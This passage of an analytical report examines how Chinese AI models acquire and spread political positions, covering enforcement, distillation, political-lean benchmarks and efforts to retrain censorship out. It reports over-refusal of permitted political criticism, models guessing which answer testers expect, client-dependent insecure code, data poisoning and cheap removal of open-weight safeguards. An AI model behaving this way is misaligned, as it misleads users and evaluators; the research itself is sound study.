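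Enforcement after launch is easier to see. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against unfiled services, weak safety filters, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and missing AI labels. By early July officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and removed nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Even in October, there were only 2,200 filed services and registered applications in total, so most of the 14,000 were presumably small products that had never filed.

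Part of the campaign covered training data and testing. The authorities in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, told companies to rerun their tests frequently. DeepSeek added anomaly-detection software to its data collection to stop malicious examples from secretly manipulating the model. This is closer to the problem of value leakage than anything in Appendix B, but an anomaly detector looks for items that differ from their neighbours. If Claude wrote all the solutions in a dataset, its habits wouldn't stand out. Xinhua doesn't say what was wrong with the nine datasets or whether a foreign model had written any of them.

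CSET's translators doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, and they are probably right about the data rules. To check those properly, an official would have to go through a company's storage and compare its records with the data it used. In 2026, the police reported data problems at most of the AI companies they inspected. The limits on answers are much easier to enforce, since anyone with access to the chatbot can ask it questions, but officials may not want to enforce even those too strictly. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, December 2025) cited people familiar with the government's thinking who said it feared that too much regulation would leave China behind the United States.

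### What a test for imported values would need

To test a model for imported values, an assessor would first have to know which foreign model's outputs it was trained on. Otherwise, an assessor who finds that the model favours personal choice can't tell whether that preference came from the foreign model, Chinese web pages or the company's own staff. The developer's records can identify the foreign model if the developer kept them honestly.

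It would also need a baseline, which, as in the imprinting study, should be a second copy of the model trained on the same problems with correct solutions from a different source. The developer can make one with fairly little compute by saving the model just before the foreign outputs go in, then briefly training two copies. An outside regulator would need the developer's help to do this.

The questions must differ from anything the developer trained the model on, including its safety examples, or the test will only measure how well the model learned that material. They should also cover subjects on which the teacher and the baseline give different answers, because otherwise the test can't show whether the student has moved towards the teacher.

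For each question, the tester would ask each model many times and record how often it takes one side, for instance personal choice over family duty. Call these shares t for the teacher, s for the student and b for the baseline. The movement towards the teacher is then the average, over all questions, of

(s − b) × d,

where d is +1 if t is higher than b and −1 if it is lower. Suppose the teacher sides with personal choice 80 per cent of the time, the baseline 50 and the student 58. The student has moved 8 points towards the teacher. If the teacher's figure had been 30 per cent, the same student would have moved 8 points away. Changes that have nothing to do with the teacher should roughly cancel out over many questions.

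This formula can show a little leakage where there is none. If b comes out too low by chance, the student seems to have moved up and d is also more likely to be +1. The tester can avoid this by questioning the baseline twice, using one set of answers to fix d and the other to calculate s − b. It would also help to repeat the calculation with several models that had no part in the training, because many chatbots share the same habits. A student that has moved just as far towards Gemini as towards Claude hasn't clearly learned from Claude.

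To detect an 8-point difference reliably, a tester needs about 600 independent answers from each model, and for a 2-point difference about 10,000. Training the models costs more than collecting these answers, because two copies of a model can differ by chance and the tester should therefore train several copies on each set of solutions. This is practical for a small model. The developer of a leading model would probably have to test a smaller one and hope that the result carries over, which is uncertain because results varied across model sizes in the experiments by Tang and colleagues.

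The closest thing to an official values test seems to be one run by the US government. State and Commerce Department officials have been asking Chinese models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English and scoring how closely the answers follow the party line, according to a memo described in *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The reported method measures a model's final position without comparing it to a teacher model or baseline, so it could not show how much of that position came from the mandate, from web pages or from another model.

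China's regulator could require developers to test for imported values, but it would have trouble setting a pass mark. For example, the service standard does not specify how a chatbot should weigh a career against caring for an ageing parent. To fail a model because its answers to that question resemble those of the American model it learned from, the state would first have to decide on the right answer. That would extend the mandate to a part of life it does not now cover.

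## What political positions the finished models take

Chinese models' answers to sensitive questions about China range from official slogans to open criticism of the government. The same model can give both, depending on the language of the question and the country its instructions place it in. Several groups outside China have measured these positions, and some of them have a product to sell or a political stake in the result.

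### The Vals AI test

The broadest recent test comes from Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models. It doesn't sell a rival model, though it can gain publicity from a striking ranking. Ozerov and Vals AI published the results in October 2026. They put hundreds of open questions to Chinese, American and other models in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. They asked for facts in some questions, and in others for opinions or judgements about how a government should behave.

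An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the Chinese government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), and mixed answers count as 0. As worded, the definition depends on agreement rather than accuracy, so confirming a true official statement also moves a model's score towards +1.

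A model's score depends heavily on whether readers count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions, gives the official position on 30, criticises the government on 10 and gives mixed answers to 10. Its score is 0.2 if readers count refusals as 0, 0.7 if they count them as +1 and 0.4 if they leave them out.

Ozerov lists 25 models in what looks like descending order of lean. The first six are all Chinese, starting with DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. But a South Korean model is seventh, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is fourteenth, below Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a model from Nvidia. A model's country of origin is therefore a fair guide to its lean, with large exceptions. When Vals AI asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, the model answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and human rights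 organisations.

DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse the official position. The service standard limits refusals, which gives developers a reason to prefer endorsement. DeepSeek's refusals are harder to reconcile with that limit, although DeepSeek may test its model on easier questions than Ozerov's.

Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in English, Russian or Spanish. American models did this too, but the difference was much larger in Chinese models. Traditional characters, which people use mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, produced slightly less favourable answers than Simplified ones.

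Vals AI also told models that they were working at a company in a particular country. Models generally showed less pro-China lean when the company was in the United States, and some became more favourable to China when it was in mainland China. Chinese models also typically showed less of this lean when Vals AI ran them in an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in many steps. In the harness, they refused less often and endorsed fewer official positions.

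Forcing models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected. The survey experiments on value transfer used multiple-choice questions, so question format may also have affected their results. In ordinary tasks, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

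### Balanced answers

The German company Aleph Alpha published harsher test results on 28 September 2026. It sells "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses, and Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of the test, points out that it gains commercially if customers distrust Chinese models. Aleph Alpha hand-picked 967 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. An automated grader decided whether each answer was balanced, repeated the party's position, dodged the question or refused it.

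Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17 and 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 per cent for Mistral Small, a French model. The remaining responses were not all propaganda. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, refused about two thirds of the questions. The categories also have no obvious place for an answer that openly criticises Beijing.

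Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions asked. In *Model Audit*, an update of an academic study of state media, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of the prompts in at least one language. That is a third of the rate that Aleph Alpha found. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the same prompts.

The Chinese models in Aleph Alpha's test mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China. But when asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced account of the country and ended by defending China's internet governance. CEIAS found this kind of shift more often in its questions about other countries. Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. The topic triggered the switch, whichever country the question was about.

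### From refusing to reframing

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared models from China and elsewhere in PNAS Nexus in 2026. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models and measured refusal rates, answer length and how often an answer was completely inaccurate. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, especially on subjects sensitive in China. Pan and Xu attribute the gap to the 2023 Interim Measures and the enforcement campaigns that followed. They also sort censored answers by whether the model rejects the question's premise, avoids the question or makes something up.

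Counting refusals misses cases where a model makes something up. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks as "a military parade". They call this state-aligned framing, meaning a response that advances the government's official account. Unlike a refusal, a fluent description gives users no sign that they should look elsewhere.

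Yang and colleagues, who work at American universities (one under a pseudonym), tested nine small open-weight models that can read images. Seven were Chinese, one was French and one was American. They showed the models 200 pictures on ten sensitive subjects. As a control, 45 of the pictures were ones that Chinese officials would accept, such as the standard portrait of Mao. They collected 21,708 responses in Chinese and English, all of which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 judged. Three human experts checked 200 of the responses, and their majority verdict matched those judgements 89.2 per cent of the time.

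The Chinese models reframed more than the other two, by a factor of 1.6 according to one judge and 3.2 according to the other. Framing was most common, at 36.5 per cent, when the researchers showed no picture and asked the model to introduce a person or event by name. For a few famous photographs, the framing persisted even when the researchers reduced the picture to a silhouette, so the models were reacting to the subject rather than details of the image.

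Across four generations of Alibaba's image-reading models, refusals fell and state-aligned framing rose. Frank had seen a similar change in text models. Part of the rise may come from better image recognition, because a model can only reframe what it recognises, and newer models presumably recognise more. The four models also differed somewhat in size, and the newest had a different design.

### Tests by governments and politicians

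CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISSI in recent notices from its parent agency, NIST), evaluates Chinese models for the US Commerce Department, as President Trump instructed in his AI Action Plan. In September 2025, it reported that three DeepSeek models had repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The department has a clear interest in the outcome of these evaluations. When the DeepSeek results were published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

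CAISI's most recent political score, from December 2025, is for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The score is the share of party talking points that the model's answer agrees with, averaged across questions. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent in Chinese, as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but a model that refused every question would presumably agree with no talking points and so appear uncensored.

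The newer evaluations cover subjects other than political positions. CAISI (2026) published results on the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards against misuse. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI's September report on GLM-5.3 deals with cyberattacks. The government may hold results that it hasn't published. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the department for months.

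*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a paper by Taiwanese legislator Ju-Chun Ko, tested 17 models in February 2026 on ten questions about Taiwan, in English and in Traditional Chinese. The questions included whether Taiwan is a country and who governs it. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge that Taiwan governs itself as a sovereign state, not evade the question, and not contain certain phrases associated with Beijing.

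| Model | Passes in Chinese, out of 10 | Passes in English, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the American and Chinese models is too wide to be due to chance. But the list of forbidden phrases includes "One China principle", so a model that accurately explained Beijing's position by its usual name would fail. Ko also reports that 15 of the 17 models show a language bias, although at least four of the 17 scored the same in both languages, including three in the table.

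Ko's most surprising claim is that Chinese models do worse in English than in Chinese, which Ko reads as a sign that their makers deliberately aim propaganda at readers abroad. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek has the largest gap, at four questions out of ten. Even if all the differences between its English and Chinese results went the same way, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. Vals AI and CAISI found the opposite pattern using many more questions or a finer score. Ko's Chinese questions were also in Traditional characters, and a model may have learned from Taiwanese websites to answer those as a Taiwanese writer would.

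### Why the language of the question matters

The mandate may be one reason why Chinese models lean further towards Beijing when they answer in Chinese. Their developers serve mainland users, so they have the most reason to correct the answers those users will read. But American models show the same effect, and their developers do not train them to pass a Chinese review.

In a 2026 paper in Nature, Waight and colleagues trace the effect to state media in the training data. Their audit compared countries and found that where the press is less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in that country's language, as Ozerov also found for Chinese. This is only a correlation, and countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways, so Waight and colleagues also looked closely at China. They found that training data included news the state had scripted or selected.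 Training on such text can make a model portray the leaders and institutions the text promotes more favourably.

This cause affects any developer that trains on Chinese web pages, whether in California or Hangzhou, even without instruction from the regulator or a teacher model. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a Chinese developer that obeyed the mandate by filtering out forbidden foreign pages would raise the share of official text in the remaining data.

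Yang and colleagues found that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing, by about the same factor in Chinese and non-Chinese models. Ozerov saw much larger language differences in Chinese models. Both findings can be true, because the same influence from Chinese text would add more percentage points in a model that already leaned towards Beijing. If a model gives the official account in 2 per cent of its English answers, tripled odds take it to about 6 per cent in Chinese, a rise of 4 points. A model that starts at 20 per cent goes to about 43 per cent, a rise of 23 points.

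If that is right, the mandate mainly affects the starting level, which is how far Chinese models lean towards Beijing even in English. This remains a conjecture because Yang and colleagues used different models and a different score from Ozerov's.

Reporters Without Borders found hardly any language effect. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, it sent more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots, and the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The group campaigns for press freedom and was looking for censorship, which it found in every language. Its testers used the public chatbots, where a provider's filters may apply equally to all languages. They could also easily have missed a shift from 7 to 26 per cent agreement without a numerical score.

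### What the mandate adds

Comparing Chinese with American models cannot isolate the effect of regulation. Liu and colleagues explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that the two groups also differ in training data, design and developers' choices. Even the average gap in political refusals changed depending on which models they included. This weakens Pan and Xu's claim that Chinese law causes the gap, although the law remains a likely cause.

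Better evidence comes from their comparisons of how the same model responded to different requests. Chinese models refused more often when a request was set in China or involved organising people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found similar priorities among censors of Chinese social media, who tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could bring people together for collective action.

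State media in the training data can hardly explain this, since official news is full of rallies in support of the government. An American teacher model would have no reason to care more about a rally in China than one elsewhere. Deliberate training or filtering to satisfy the Chinese authorities explains both details. The models also refused some plain criticism, which the censors of social media often leave alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company liable for forbidden answers, and not for excessive refusals, will draw the line too widely. (The service standard's limit on refusals should restrain this a little.)

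The falsehoods in some answers also seem to result from training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models frequently made false statements about the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, but occasionally answered correctly. The correct answers would be hard to explain if Alibaba had only removed the facts from the training data.

Some refusals have nothing to do with politics, Chinese or otherwise. A political request can also ask for something harmful, and a model may refuse it for that reason. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two reasons in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* They reduced each of 3,600 prompts to a harmless question, whether the model could answer questions about the topic, and counted a refusal of that question as censorship. They tested seven models, including American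 and French ones, and most refused at least some of these questions. A tester who counts refusals from Chinese models therefore needs to compare them with refusals from models made elsewhere, and preferably also with refusals of equally risky requests that are not political.

### Whether criticism of Beijing comes from American teachers

Ozerov's list doesn't show that the companies that distilled the most have the most critical models, as one would expect if Chinese models had learned to criticise their government from Claude or GPT. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Models from four of them, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, take five of the six most pro-China places on the list. The two Chinese models that lean least come from Xiaomi and from Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, neither of which the agencies named.

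This is weak evidence against leakage. Xiaomi and Ant may have used American outputs without attracting attention, or trained on another Chinese company's model that had itself been trained on them. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have imported American opinions and then corrected them more thoroughly. Still, a critical answer from a Chinese model is very little evidence of whether its developer distilled from an American one.

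The models could have learned the same opinions from ordinary English web pages. Every large model trains on these pages, and they contain far more about human rights in China than a collection of coding solutions does. Under either explanation, a model would be more critical in English, as Ozerov and CAISI observed.

Light enforcement, another common explanation, can explain why critical opinions survive in a finished model, but not where they came from. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, an amateur benchmark built from Wikipedia articles, raises the possibility that Chinese laboratories have some freedom in how much they censor, because results varied between models. The spread in Ozerov's list is consistent with this. A developer may also concentrate its corrections on Chinese-language answers and leave the English ones mostly unchanged.

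The result with agent harnesses is more suggestive. According to Anthropic and the American agencies, much of what the Chinese companies took from American models was material for coding agents. If a student model picked up its teacher's habits along with the agent work, those habits might show most when it works as an agent. But the same result could occur without an American teacher if a developer wrote its political safety examples as ordinary chats and the corrections didn't carry over to the agent format. Ozerov's test can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to repeat the test on a Chinese model whose agent training used no foreign outputs, if any developer could document one.

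Aleph Alpha found a possible case of leakage in the other direction. It tested Nemotron Cascade 2, from the American company Nvidia, and found the Chinese party line in 17 per cent of the answers. DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in the model's further training, or one in 2,700, according to Jarvis AI. Aleph Alpha links the answers to those examples. Such a small share could matter if many of the examples were about Chinese politics, because fine-tuning has the most effect on the subjects it covers. In that case Nemotron would have learned the opinions from text that stated them, which is much easier to explain than learning them from mathematics. Nvidia could test this explanation by repeating the further training without the 3,500 examples and asking the questions again.

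To find the source of critical answers in a Chinese model, a developer could train two copies of a base model on an American model's solutions to some programming problems and two on a Chinese model's solutions to the same problems. The developer would then give one copy in each pair its usual political training and ask all four about China, in Chinese and in English. Because a base model doesn't hold conversations, it would get similar questions written as documents to continue.

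Suppose that before the political training, 60 per cent of answers from the American model's student criticise the government, compared with 45 per cent from the Chinese model's student. If repeated runs give the same result, the 15-point difference comes from the teachers. If the figures fall to 30 and 28 per cent after the political training, it has removed most of the teachers' influence and much of the criticism. If instead both students and the base model start at 55 per cent, the criticism predates both teachers and most likely comes from the web. Running the political training once with only Chinese-language examples and once with English ones added would show how much of the criticism in English remains because the training didn't target it.

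Even the base model's training data may include web pages with text that ChatGPT wrote, as the data for Qwen2.5 and the base model behind R1 did. Some opinions that seem to come from the English web could therefore come from a foreign model. To find out, a developer would have to remove that text before pre-training, which costs far more than four rounds of fine-tuning.

Chinese politics is also the subject on which developers work hardest to correct their models, so preferences picked up from foreign models are less likely to show up there. Developers do much less to correct their models on broader moral and social values, which *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) examines.

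## What open-weight release carries across borders

Chinese models' political positions reach users abroad mainly because anyone can download the weights. Foreign companies adapt the weights and build them into products, often under another name. Other companies train their own models on a Chinese model's answers. Downloaded weights keep the political training, but a model trained on a Chinese model's answers about finance may pick up almost none of it.

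### Chinese weights in foreign products

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that by March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. Two committees of the House of Representatives later examined how three American companies use Chinese models and published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026.

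Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 and drew criticism for this in March, Semafor reports. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so payments to those developers can't be used to measure how widely American companies use these models.

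A model behaves the same after it is renamed, but the record of its origin can be lost. The House Homeland Security Committee, one of the two committees behind the report, warns that a company can adapt a model, rename it and distribute it inside other products without disclosing where it came from.

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour mostly on the subjects it covers, as the survey experiments by Liu and colleagues showed. A Qwen model fine-tuned on Airbnb's support cases probably still answers questions about Taiwan much as Qwen does, but hardly any guest will ask one. It matters more whether the assistant tends to side with the guest or the host in a dispute, and there seems to be no public test of that.

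To look for political effects in a model's ordinary work, Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. The results appear in the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). At least one standard attack worked on 70 per cent of the programs for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

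These gaps would be serious if they held up. But Hirundo reported on the one task out of 11 with the clearest gap, which makes a chance result more likely. The company also sells the remedy. It says its study can't show whether anyone created the gaps on purpose.

### National models built on Chinese weights

Governments that want a model for their own languages can save a lot of money by starting from someone else's weights. Singapore's SEA-LION has a version built on Qwen. *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore’s Qwen-based SEA-LION variant* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary credited to Claude, argues that such projects import a layer of Chinese state values by default. SEA-LION's makers don't seem to have published a test of its answers on Chinese politics before and after their own training. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether they found or corrected any inherited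 positions.

The Japanese models that Ito and Takaguchi tested are a better guide, since some of them kept official Chinese positions after retraining. A team that adds Malay or Thai text to Qwen improves its grasp of those languages, but has no reason to rewrite the model's answers about the South China Sea unless somebody checks them. For users in Manila or Hanoi, those answers concern their own country's territory.

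The effect may be weaker in some languages. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and three other models did not treat as harmful. When they translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. A national model may therefore show less of the political training if it is used mostly in a language the Chinese developer paid little attention to, even if the national model's makers did nothing to counter that training.

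### Training on a Chinese model's answers

American companies can also train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones. Staunstrup (2026) reports in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* that in July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies for distilling American models, and said officials were finding American watermarks in many Chinese ones. Anthropic, at least, has watermarked only models released since August. China's commerce ministry countered on 27 July that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA.

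The ministry has a point that American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models. Nvidia, for one, used examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models to train Nemotron Cascade 2. But an American company can download an open-weight Chinese model and collect as many answers as it likes on its own computers, so it doesn't need false accounts.

Naseh and colleagues found very little of R1's censorship in DeepSeek's own distilled models, six smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. Each model gave a refusal or a stock official answer to between 15 and 30 of the 10,030 prompts (0.15 to 0.30 per cent), all of which R1 censors by definition. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen, and Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have slipped into the training data. Later papers, including *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, nonetheless cite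 the study as evidence that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it.

They then tested how many censored answers it would take to make a model censor. They added censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 10 such answers, the model censored 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 per cent. It also began to censor other sensitive subjects that the added answers didn't cover, while its scores on mathematics and science stayed roughly the same. Qwen is itself a Chinese model, which may have made it quicker to learn to censor. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer who distils from R1 should worry more about a handful of political answers than about thousands of mathematical ones.

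The company CTGT ran a similar test with an American student model in July 2026. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek V4 Flash's work on financial problems. They then asked both models about sensitive Chinese subjects, pairing each question with a similar one about another country. DeepSeek's answer about the Great Leap Forward famine cited weather and mismanagement and gave no death toll, while its answer about the Soviet famine in Ukraine named Stalin and put the deaths at three to five million.

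Four American models scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The gap is the score on the Chinese question minus the score on its pair, averaged over up to 76 pairs on core political subjects:

| Model | Questions about China | Paired questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected work | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
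| GPT-OSS-120B trained on DeepSeek's work | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

GPT-OSS shows no sign of DeepSeek's censorship after learning from its output. The paired comparison makes this convincing, because a model that had only become more cautious about massacres and famines in general would score higher in both columns. But Semafor notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and can't explain why the censorship did not transfer. CTGT also sells customised models to financial companies, which gives it a commercial interest in its finding that GPT-OSS learned as much from its own corrected work as from DeepSeek's.

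A base model seems to be more susceptible. In an informal experiment, training a small Llama base model on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 20,000 general prompts made it deny about 35 per cent of documented facts that embarrass the Chinese government, up from about 1 per cent. A filter had already removed the four items it flagged as sensitive about China. Adding 660 questions about China to the training data lowered the figure to about 5 per cent when the answers came from a more honest model, and raised it to 48 per cent when they came from Qwen.

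These results may be compatible. GPT-OSS had already been through OpenAI's full training, and further training on finance data didn't change how it answered political questions. The Llama base model had no established pattern of political answers and picked up Qwen's, as expected if values settle during fine-tuning, as Bhatia and colleagues found. The studies also measured different things. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock phrases, so they could have missed a fluent answer that denies a fact. A company that fine-tunes a finished American model on Chinese finance data is probably taking a small risk with the model's political answers. The risk is larger if the company has Qwen write most of the fine-tuning data for a new model.

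China's official line can also spread through text alone, without a Chinese model. ‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how researchers from the Nature study of state media trained an older Llama model on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave the answer more favourable to Beijing nearly 80 per cent of the time. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that ten commercial models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism set in countries that restrict speech, against 14 per cent elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. An American product that refuses to criticise Xi therefore does not necessarily contain Chinese weights.

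### Training the politics out

Several companies have tried to remove the political layer from Chinese models. Soon after Qwen 2 came out in 2024, a tester quoted by Willison (2024) found that some fine-tuned versions already seemed to have lost it. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, which the AI search company Perplexity released in early 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on them. In October 2026 Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B with what it calls a "targeted weight edit", and Hirundo released a modified Qwen3-Coder.

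| Modified model | Test | Censored before | Censored after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | 10,030 prompts chosen because R1 censors them | 100% | 0% |
| Interpretic AI's Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions, in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder | Hirundo's own 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |

Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 and had no stake in it. The other two results come from the companies that made the models, and the anoni.net community had found no outside replication by 1 November. Interpretic used the questions that Pan and Xu had put to Chinese and foreign models, which is better than writing its own. But Interpretic doesn't name the model that judged the answers, has published neither code nor a paper, and tested the political questions only in Chinese. It also warns that a full answer may still be incorrect.

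R1 1776 shows why that warning matters. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers with those of the original R1, which they got to answer by changing the prompt. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58 per cent of comparisons, and another OpenAI model did so in 62.5 per cent. Retraining had made R1 1776 willing to discuss the dissident Qin Yongmin, but it described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false.

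The correction may not last either, since Liu and colleagues found that a reversed leaning is easy to change back. A company that fine-tunes R1 1776 for its own purposes could bring back some of the old answers. None of the three makers appears to have tested for this.

All three models were corrected on Chinese politics because customers ask for that. Anything else that entered the weights from the Chinese developer or an American teacher model is presumably still there. Hirundo is a partial exception because it also checked its code results. After the change, the three security gaps were no longer statistically significant, but in a further comparison, code written for the American contractor was still less secure than code written for a neutral client.

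Removing one kind of restriction can also affect others. In *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), Multiverse Computing says its versions of two Chinese models answer political questions but still refuse harmful ones. Downstream users don't have to preserve those refusals, and the House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars.

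### The House report and its critics

The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove because their derivatives are hard to trace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. In its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China says China is trying to get American companies "addicted".

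The committees say that a company that adopts a model also adopts its developers' priorities and assumptions, and that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing. The think tank CNAS (2026) had similarly argued in June that widespread use embeds Communist Party ideology in foreign systems even if officials in Beijing do nothing. Both are right that weights carry political training abroad. Neither the tests of distilled models nor the three company cases show how much of that training reaches someone rebooking a flat or ordering dinner.

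The comparison with Huawei is also inexact. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government does next, although it depends on Alibaba for new versions. Running the model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge.

The committees' recommendations fall under five headings, including building an American alternative, identifying which models are running where, and punishing illicit distillation. In *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Bot Mutiny found no allegation in the parts of the report it reviewed that any of the three companies had broken the law. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the report as cautioning companies against using these models. GSA had already dropped its proposed ban on foreign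 AI in government purchasing.

Critics of restrictions say they would cost a lot and achieve little. When the committees wrote to DoorDash in the summer, Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is state media and could be expected to take this position, but some American lawyers make similar criticisms. Jane Horvath, a partner at Gibson Dunn and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, told Semafor that CTGT's results call a ban into question because the models are raw materials. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) instead recommends legal protection for American developers who release open weights, so that companies have an alternative to Chinese models.

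That proposal assumes that companies choose Chinese models on their merits, and the evidence mostly supports this. The committees themselves attribute adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Censorship has not kept Chinese models from competing abroad, although ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that observers in 2023 expected it to. A Chinese developer therefore has little commercial reason to prepare a separate export version without the political training.

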